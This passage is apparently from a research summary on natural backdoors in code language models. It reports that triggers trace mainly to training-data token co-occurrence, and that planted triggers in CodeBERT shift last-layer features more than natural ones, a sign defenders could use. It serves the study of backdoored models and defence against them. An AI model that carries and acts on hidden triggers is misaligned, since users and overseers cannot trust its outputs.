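Like Tao and colleagues, they trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Triggers transferred better between models fine-tuned on the same data than between models with the same architecture, and changing the training settings made little difference. Every trigger they examined also contained at least one token that occurred unusually often with the target in the training data. Removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing another token. However, such tokens had little effect on their own, so the combination matters too. The removal experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't directly test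 the data's role because it changed only the triggers, not the training data.

In CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, planted triggers moved the latent features in the last of its 12 layers by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers. Inputs with planted triggers formed separate groups in that layer, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean ones. A defender who has recovered a trigger could measure this shift to help judge whether someone planted it, though the comparison covers only one model and one task.
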